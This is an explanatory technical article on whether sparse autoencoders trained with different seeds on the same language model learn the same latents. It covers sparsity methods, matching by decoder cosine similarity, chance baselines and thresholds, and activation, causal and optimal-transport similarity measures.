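# Run-to-run consistency of sparse autoencoders trained on one fixed model

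## Sparse autoencoders and what differs between two training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions that it learns during training. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computations. Researchers often read the dictionary as a list of things the model represents, such as Arabic script or the percent sign. But training a second SAE on the same model and text, with only the random starting point changed, produces a different dictionary, sometimes very different, which casts doubt on that reading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,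 Paulo and Belrose (2026) found only about 30% overlap between two large SAEs for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Trying to interpret an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

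In the linear picture, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this picture and adds a hypothesis about why neurons are hard to interpret. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. Features stored this way interfere with each other because their directions partly overlap, but the interference is small when features are rare and seldom occur together. In the paper's smallest demonstration, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the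 features were common, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, but when they were rare, it stored more of them at oblique angles.

Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions without it. If the hypothesis is correct, working out which features are present in an activation means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. This is possible only because nearly all the unknowns are zero, which is why the autoencoder has to be sparse.

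### The equations

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a list of $n$ non-negative numbers $z$, most of them zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that enforces sparsity and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over a very large sample of activations,

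$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises activations that use too many directions, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

A latent is one unit of the SAE. It consists of a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its bias, which determine when the latent fires, and the matching column $d_i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The columns $d_i$ form the dictionary, and the number of latents $n$ is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

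Much of the literature calls a latent a "feature", which blurs the question of whether two runs agree. Paulo and Belrose use "latent" for a part of the SAE and "feature" for the property of the model that the latent may represent. Two SAEs have no parts in common, so a "shared latent" means a latent in one run that has a close counterpart in the other.

### Five ways to enforce sparsity

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$ and $S$. The original recipe, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and applies an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, $S(z) = \sum_i z_i$. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent cannot use it.

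The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which makes active latents smaller than they should be. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one latent should have the value 1. Training minimises $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the SAE reconstructs one half instead of one. The paper's Gated SAE splits the encoder into a gate, which determines whether a latent is active, and a second path, which estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, and an extra reconstruction term trains the gate to select useful latents.

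A few months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is the number of active latents, and training estimates the missing gradient from values close to the threshold.

In TopK, Gao and colleagues keep the $k$ largest values for each token, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction loss alone, without a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so one token can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. Because this makes a token's result depend on the other tokens in its batch, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the batch selection with a fixed threshold after training.

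Four quantities describe the outcome:

- L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually as an average. TopK fixes it at $k$. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to reach the L0 they want by tuning $\lambda$.
- Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the error of always guessing the mean activation.
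- Activation frequency is the fraction of tokens on which a latent fires. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues it typically lay between one token in a thousand and one in a million.
- A dead latent never fires, or almost never. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens of silence. Without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die; with them, 7% in their largest SAE.

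The cutoff for calling a latent "dead" is a convention. Barez and colleagues mention one token in ten thousand as a possible threshold, which would classify as dead many of the rarer latents that Bricken and colleagues counted as alive. The choice affects comparisons between runs because reconstruction gives a dead latent no training signal. Its direction stays roughly where it was when the latent stopped firing, so there is little reason to expect the same direction in another run.

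### Differences that do not count

Two SAEs can have very different weights and still compute the same function, because the order of the latents doesn't affect the output. For example, an SAE with two latents and no biases can reconstruct activations with two coordinates by using one latent for each coordinate. The first latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both $(1, 0)$, and the second's are both $(0, 1)$. For the activation $(3, 1)$, the latents take the values 3 and 1, and the reconstruction is $3 \cdot (1,0) + 1 \cdot (0,1) = (3,1)$. If the two latents are swapped, encoder and decoder together, their values become 1 and 3, but the output is still $(3,1)$. An SAE of width $n$ has $n!$ such orderings, all computing the same function. Comparing latent 1 of one run with latent 1 of another is therefore uninformative, and any measure of agreement has to pair up the latents first.

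A ReLU SAE has a second freedom, the scale of each latent. If we double the first latent's encoder vector and halve its decoder vector, the latent takes the value 6 but still writes $6 \cdot (0.5, 0) = (3, 0)$. Training can therefore reduce an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, dividing the encoder by 100 and multiplying the decoder by 100 cuts that latent's penalty from 3 to 0.03. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one, which removes the freedom to rescale. *Jumping Ahead* describes an alternative that weights each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, normalise the decoder vectors after training, which is enough for comparing directions. A TopK SAE has less freedom to rescale, because rescaling one latent can change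 whether it ranks among the $k$ largest.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) identifies reordering and positive rescaling as the exact symmetries of an SAE, but notes that an approximate freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together. In the toy SAE, rotating both latents by 45 degrees makes them point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The activation $(3,0)$ then needs two latents instead of one, which a sparsity rule can penalise, but $(3,1)$ needs two latents in either version. If most of the data looks like $(3,1)$, a rule that only counts active latents hardly distinguishes the two dictionaries, although no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

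### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and so fixes every random choice the program makes. For an SAE, the main random choice is the initial weights. The encoder and decoder often start as transposes of each other, so one random draw sets both. The seed may also set the order of the training data. Bricken and colleagues add another random choice. At four points during training, they restart dead latents from randomly chosen inputs, favouring those that the SAE reconstructs badly.

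Studies differ in what they vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so the disagreement they report comes only from the initial weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also varied only the initial weights in their experiments on synthetic data. Other studies let the seed change the data order as well, so their figures combine the two effects. Using the same seed for every SAE can also mislead. Google DeepMind did this in its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared starting point partly explains an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

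In all such comparisons, both SAEs train on activations from the same language model, so any difference between their dictionaries comes from the SAE training. Bricken and colleagues instead trained two language models from different seeds and fitted an SAE to each. They found, for example, a latent for Arabic script in both SAEs, with activations that correlated at 0.91. A mismatch in that design could come from the language models or from the SAEs.

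### Why the starting point matters

The SAE loss is not convex, as the toy SAE shows. If it were convex, shaped like a single bowl, the starting point would matter little, because gradient descent would approach the same minimum loss from anywhere. On a convex loss, the midpoint between two equally good solutions is never worse than either. The original and swapped versions of the toy SAE both reconstruct $(3,1)$ perfectly, but averaging their weights gives both latents encoder and decoder vectors of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each latent then takes the value 2, the reconstruction is $(2,2)$, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2.

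Two runs can end in different local optima, where no small change of weights lowers the loss. Some of these optima differ only in the order of their latents, which is harmless, but others have dictionaries with different directions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the latter, and suggest that TopK may increase it because its output jumps when a latent enters or leaves the top $k$. They offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it separately. It also doesn't account for the size of the disagreement, since a non-convex problem can still have good solutions that nearly coincide, and they remark that one might have expected more overlap than they found.

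### Why anyone expected agreement

The expectation came largely from a hope about safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing cannot provide this, since no test covers every input. They argued that being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a large step towards it, because researchers could then make statements about everything the model represents. The useful statement would be that no feature for deception takes part in particular computations. They expected even a safe model to have such a feature, since any model that represents the world will represent deceit. Olah (2023) took up the same idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term aims, with the example claim that "a model will never lie", and called it vague and highly speculative.

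Researchers have also treated recurrence across runs as evidence that a feature is real. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found that more than half the latents fired extremely rarely and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. This direction recurred across random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it belonged to the model rather than being an artefact of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a similar cluster of very rare latents but judged it to be an artefact of training. Recurrence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since two runs of the same procedure can share its flaws.

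When features fail to recur across runs, it is harder to hope that SAEs can produce a full list of a network's features. As Paulo and Belrose observe, that hope seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it. If a second run finds features that the first missed, the first list was incomplete, and a claim about "all features" based on it covers only the features that run found.

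## Matching latents by direction

Researchers usually check whether a latent from one run has a counterpart in another by comparing the directions of the latents' vectors. This requires only the weights of the two SAEs and is unaffected by the order and scale of the latents. But researchers can turn directions into a measure of agreement in several ways, and the results can differ greatly for the same pair of SAEs.

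### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most studies compare decoder vectors. Below, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the decoder vectors of one SAE, A, and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are those of a second SAE, B, trained with a different seed.

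However, comparing decoder vectors ignores the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn a decoder vector in the right direction for a feature while the latent almost never fires for it, because other latents fill the top $k$. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity of decoder vectors and similarity of firing patterns can vary independently.

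### Nearest neighbours or one-to-one pairs

The simplest way to pair latents is to give each latent of A its nearest neighbour in B, the latent with the highest cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used maximum cosine similarities to compare SAEs from different seeds. They credit a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with an earlier comparison across seeds.

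Under this rule, several latents of A can have the same partner in B. One-to-one matching rules that out. It uses each latent once and chooses, out of all $n!$ possible pairings $\pi$, the one with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all, in a time that grows with the cube of $n$.

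Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2 is B1, and that of A3 is B3. The MMCS is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.857. If a similarity of 0.7 is enough for a latent to count as shared, all three latents of A are shared. In one-to-one matching, only one latent of A can be matched to B1. If A1 is matched to B1, A2 is matched to B2, and the total similarity is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.97. If A2 is matched to B1 and A1 to B2, the total is 1.82. The first matching is chosen because its total is higher, and it gives a mean of 0.657 and two shared latents.

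MMCS can also depend on which SAE comes first, although in this example the order makes no difference. Starting from B, the highest similarities are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.72, which gives 0.657 again. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) deals with this dependence by averaging the scores from the two orders.

The better rule depends on the question. Nearest-neighbour matching is right for someone who has studied A2 and wants to know whether a second run would have found it, because B contains a latent very similar to A2. But the dictionaries also differ, since A uses two latents where B uses one, and B2 resembles nothing in A. When we start from A, only one-to-one matching reveals these differences.

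The choice of rule has made little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose applied both rules to SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the shared fraction hardly changed. Most latents had the same similarity under either rule. Where the nearest neighbour was closer than the assigned partner, it had been assigned to another latent, as B1 is in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched by either rule were matched by both. They use nearest neighbours because this takes much less computation and gives each latent its own score. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match 65,536 latents one-to-one, which is practical for one pair of SAEs but not for thousands. The rules would differ more for dictionaries with many near-duplicates, as in the example, so these results do not apply to every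 SAE.

### Means, shares and a stricter rule

One-to-one matching leads to the best-known summary score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their *Position* paper, define it as

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}) \rvert$$

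With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs, and in their experience two or three runs are enough for a stable figure. Three runs give three pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run belongs to two of them, so an error bar that treats them as independent is too narrow.

The absolute value in PW-MCC comes from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign matters in an SAE because a latent's activation is never negative. A latent that writes $d$ and one that writes $-d$ push the reconstruction in opposite directions, but PW-MCC would treat them as a perfect match. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

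Some evidence suggests that similarity between runs indicates how well SAEs recover the true directions. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations generated from known dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 directions. Across methods and settings, the mean similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with the similarity to the true dictionary. The correlation may be lower among SAEs of similar quality, because the settings ranged from easy to very hard, which helps to produce a high correlation.

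The main alternative to a mean is the shared fraction, the proportion of latents whose cosine similarity to their match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose match latents twice, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The similarity averaged 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others.

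An experiment by Jedryszek and Crook, who applied three measures to the same SAEs, shows how much the extra condition matters. They used three seeds to train SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Some runs had an additional L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small.

| Measure | No weight penalty | L2 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.48 | 0.39 |
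| Nearest decoder vector above 0.7 | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| Shared under the strict rule, all latents | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Shared under the strict rule, live latents only | 1.7% | 22.5% |

Without the penalty, nearly half of the latents had a close counterpart by decoder direction, but fewer than one in fifty met the strict rule. The penalty reduced agreement on the first two measures but increased it sevenfold on the third. Dead latents probably explain part of this difference, since the penalty causes many latents to collapse, and these lower any average over the whole dictionary. The share nearly doubles in the last row, which excludes them.

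The strict rule can also reject pairs of latents that behave alike. If activations never vary along some direction, the encoder's weights in that direction have no effect on which inputs make the latent fire, beyond a constant that the bias can absorb. Two runs may end with different random values for those weights, so their encoder vectors differ even though the latents behave alike. A penalty on the weights would shrink these random values. MNIST images have border pixels that are almost always blank, so this effect might account for some of the gap between 48% and 1.7%. However, Jedryszek and Crook changed the pairing rule and added the encoder condition at the same time, so their figures do not separate the two effects.

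### Reappearance over many runs

A comparison of two runs gives one verdict for each latent, and a different second run might have given another. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a latent has a counterpart in a newly trained SAE. They take one SAE as the anchor, train $N$ more with other seeds, and count how many contain a sufficiently similar decoder vector:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j\, \cos\!\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta \right\}$$

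Here $b_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th decoder vector of run $k$, $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment $N$ is 95, so a latent with counterparts in 38 of the other runs has a reappearance probability of 0.4. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95, which requires counterparts in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means counterparts in no more than four.

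The average reappearance probability over all latents is the expected shared fraction between the anchor and a new run. The individual probabilities contain more information. A shared fraction of 75% could mean that every latent has a 75% chance of reappearing, or that three quarters of them always reappear and the rest never do. Two runs are not enough to distinguish these cases, and only the second has a fixed core of latents worth looking for.

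The number of runs also affects what "stable" means. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same matching rule but compares against two other runs in its main experiments and four in a check. It labels a latent stable if it reappears in all of them and unstable if it reappears in none. The rest get no label. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would be labeled stable 64% of the time with two other runs and 41% of the time with four. With 95 runs and a cutoff of 0.95, it would almost never be labeled stable.

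### What chance alone produces

Two unrelated dictionaries do not score zero, because matching picks the best of many candidates. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best match for a latent among $n$ random directions therefore has a cosine of about

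$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

With 32,768 latents and 768 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{20.8/768}$, or about 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates the value, and a fuller calculation gives 0.15. Doubling the width hardly changes the result, since the formula depends on $n$ only through its logarithm. The dimension has a larger effect, and reducing it to 128 raises the formula's result to 0.40.

A mean similarity is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level, especially in small models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, which has 128-dimensional activations. The MMCS between seeds levelled off at 0.73, only 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, the ratio reached 4.3 to 4.7. These ratios exaggerate the contrast, because if chance gives 0.30,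 even identical dictionaries can score no more than 3.3 times chance. A fairer measure is how far a score has moved from chance towards 1. By that measure, 0.73 is 61% of the way if chance is 0.30 and 68% if chance is 0.15.

The baseline also has to use the same search as the score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 for matched latents against a random baseline of 0.034. But the baseline picks candidates at random, while the matching picks the most similar decoder vectors, so the comparison overstates how far the matches exceed chance. The SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, show the size of this effect. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, but the best match among 16,384 random directions reaches about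 0.2. Without a weight penalty, the mean maximum cosine of these SAEs was at most 0.32, which is nine times the average for random pairs but only 1.6 times the value for the best random match.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends a separate random baseline for every measure. For example, one-to-one matching lowers the chance level because not every latent can have its best match, while taking absolute values raises it. The paper also describes SAEs trained on limited compute. Their reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity of their decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of chance.

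Shared fractions need much less correction for chance, because random directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. That value is 19 standard deviations from zero in 768 dimensions and nearly eight in 128 dimensions.

Scoring above random directions is only weak evidence that two dictionaries share latents, however. Activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions, so two dictionaries that merely follow the main directions of the data will score above chance without agreeing on individual latents. The training procedure can also raise agreement. In Liu's small transformer, restarting dead latents pushed the MMCS up to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below the level of runs without restarts. A stricter control is to train SAEs on a randomly initialised model. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the stable fraction collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, while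 SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. The agreement they measured therefore depends on what the model has learned, not only on how the SAEs were trained.

### Is 0.7 the right threshold?

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Since 0.7 squared is 0.49, each vector accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Two latents that both match a third at 0.7 can even be at right angles to each other, so chaining matches from run to run is risky. The reappearance probability avoids this problem by comparing every run directly with the anchor.

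The best argument for a threshold in this region is that similarities tend to form two groups. For the 32,768-latent SAEs on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found one cluster of close matches and another of largely unrelated pairs. If few pairs lie between the clusters, the exact threshold has little effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold for several types of SAE, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for every type, but the types stayed in the same order. Comparisons between SAE types are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

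A threshold should also separate latents that represent the same feature from latents that don't. Song and colleagues tested this indirectly. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, then used language models to explain each latent and to rate from 1 to 10 how alike the two explanations in each pair were. They averaged the ratings over 20 pairs from each range of latent similarity.

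| Cosine similarity | Similarity of explanations | Share of all matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

Direction is clearly related to meaning, and the biggest jump is between the last two rows. But the last row covers 0.58 to 1, so the table cannot show whether pairs at 0.65 are any worse than pairs at 0.75. It supports a cutoff somewhere in the upper half of the scale but does not determine the exact value.

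Paulo and Belrose give examples of pairs above and below the threshold. In a pair with a similarity of 0.75, both explanations concerned percent signs. In a pair with a similarity of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. They selected the examples for contrast, choosing pairs with two good explanations above the threshold and pairs with one good and one poor explanation below it, so the examples illustrate the difference but do not test the threshold.

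### How a high mean can go with a low share

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose report a shared fraction of 30% for their largest SAE. These figures need not describe very different dictionaries, because PW-MCC averages the cosines of all matched pairs, while the shared fraction counts only pairs whose cosine is high enough. A pair with a cosine of 0.65 contributes to the mean but does not count as shared. If half the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the mean is 0.80 and the shared fraction is 50%.

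If a fraction $s$ of the pairs lies above 0.7, the mean cosine can be at most $s + 0.7(1 - s)$, so a mean of 0.80 requires $s$ to be at least one third. The shared fraction could also be as high as 100%, if every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.80. The strict rule can lower the share further, even to zero, because a mean over decoder vectors doesn't limit how much the encoders differ.

But arithmetic alone doesn't explain the whole gap. The shares of pairs in the table of explanations, combined with a mean of 0.80, imply that at least nearly half of the latents in those SAEs have a decoder match above 0.7. The rest of the gap to 30% must come from the encoder condition or from differences between the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were eight times as wide and were trained on a much larger model.

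Reporting both the mean similarity and the fraction of pairs above a threshold avoids much of the confusion. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports both for an SAE with only 15 latents, which had a mean similarity of 0.886 over five seeds, with 93.3% of pairs above 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean, the median and the fractions above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Readers can therefore distinguish a dictionary whose latents all match moderately well from one where half match very well and the other half are unrelated.

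## Matching latents by when they fire and what they do

A latent's decoder vector determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction, but not when. If someone uses a latent from one run to remove a feature from a model, and wants to do the same with its match from another run, the two latents need to agree on both. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* also compares latents by when they fire and by how they affect the model's output, and works out how these comparisons relate to the cosine similarity of decoder vectors.

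### Activation similarity

Let $z_i(x)$ be the value that latent $i$ of SAE A takes on an activation $x$, and $z'_j(x)$ the value of latent $j$ of SAE B. Their activation similarity is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i\, z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the latents always fire together with proportional strength and 0 if they never fire on the same token. The formula doesn't subtract the means, so latents that fire often score above zero by coincidence. Two latents that fire independently, each on a quarter of all tokens and always with the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25.

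The proof that activation similarity and decoder similarity can vary independently uses two small examples. In the first, every activation is $x = z g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction of length one and the strength $z$ varies. An SAE can reconstruct this exactly with two latents that both have the decoder vector $g$, one firing when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is larger. The cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is 1, but their activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation is $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. Two latents with decoder vectors $g_1$ and $g_2$ reconstruct this exactly when both take the value $z$. Their activation similarity is then 1, but their decoder cosine is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. Both reconstructions are already perfect, so better reconstruction would not make the two measures agree.

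The proof applies to a given pair of latents, not to each latent's best match. If two runs both learned the dictionary in the first example, every latent would have a perfect counterpart, but the decoder vectors wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two candidates it was.

In trained SAEs, the two measures can give very different shared fractions. The same paper reports on five SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. With nearest-neighbour matching and a threshold of 0.7, 1.1% of latents were shared by decoder direction and about 30% by activation similarity. Coincidence probably explains part of the gap, because 16 of the 64 latents fire on every token and so overlap a great deal.

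The choice of matching method matters less for ranking types of SAE. Choi and colleagues matched latents of SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, once by decoder vectors and once by how strongly the latents fired on 50,000 images, and the types ranked in the same order both times. The choice may matter more for deciding when to stop training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises decoder agreement between runs, while agreement in activations and in function lags behind.

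### Causal similarity

Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when we remove each latent. Let $F$ be the function that the rest of the model computes, from the activation $x$ to an output such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent $i$, whose decoder vector is $a_i$, changes the output by

$$e_i(x) = F(x - z_i(x)\, a_i) - F(x)$$

Removing latent $j$ of the other SAE, with decoder vector $b_j$, gives a change $e'_j(x)$ in the same way. The causal similarity of the two latents is

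$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,e_i \cdot e'_j\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e'_j\rVert^2}}$$

This formula becomes simpler if each removal is small enough for $F$ to be roughly linear. The change is then about $-z_i J a_i$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of $F$'s slopes. If $J$ is also the same for every input, it separates from the average over tokens, and the linearised causal similarity is a product of two factors:

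$$s^{\text{lin}}_{ij} = \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J a_i,\, J b_j)$$

The second factor is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors after the rest of the model has transformed them. It lies between −1 and 1, so the similarity of two latents' effects can't exceed their activation similarity. Decoder similarity doesn't set such a limit. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, decoder vectors along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers discard the $u$ components, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Perpendicular decoder vectors can also have identical effects.

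In a real language model $J$ changes from one input to the next, so the factorisation is only approximate. A similar limit still holds if activation similarity gives more weight to tokens on which the latents have large effects. Only experiments can show how often decoder similarity misleads in practice. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a correlation of 0.657 between a latent's cosine similarity to a feature's direction and how specific the effect of removing the latent was to that feature.

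### Split latents and partial matches

Suppose that run A has one latent for percent signs, while run B has two with the same decoder vector, one firing in financial texts and the other everywhere else, which together do exactly what A's latent does. Matching by decoder direction gives a cosine of 1 for both, which hides the split. If 80% of the A latent's energy (its average squared activation) comes from financial texts, its activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ with the financial latent and $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ with the other. If B had instead split the latent into three parts with equal energy, each similarity would be 0.58, and A's latent would count as unshared at a threshold of 0.7 even though B reproduces it perfectly.

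Optimal transport can represent such partial matches. It originally described the cheapest way to move piles of earth into holes of given sizes. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* treats the latents of A as piles and those of B as holes:

1. Each latent gets a weight, its energy divided by the total energy of its SAE's latents. We can call the weights $p_i$ for A and $q_j$ for B. Each set sums to 1.
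2. Each pair gets a cost, $c_{ij} = 2(1 - \rho_{ij})$, which runs from 0 for latents that always fire together to 2 for latents that never do.
3. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{ij}$, the amount moved from latent $i$ to latent $j$. Row $i$ must sum to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$. The method picks the plan with the lowest total cost $\sum_{ij} c_{ij}P_{ij}$ plus a small penalty, with coefficient $\varepsilon$, that favours spreading the weight and makes the plan unique.
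4. The fraction of latent $i$ assigned to latent $j$ is $P_{ij}/p_i$. Seen from the other side, the same amount is the fraction $P_{ij}/q_j$ of latent $j$.

For the percent-sign latents alone, the plan assigns 80% of A's latent to the financial latent and 20% to the other. The total cost is still 0.39 rather than 0, so a split counts as disagreement even when the fractions describe it correctly.

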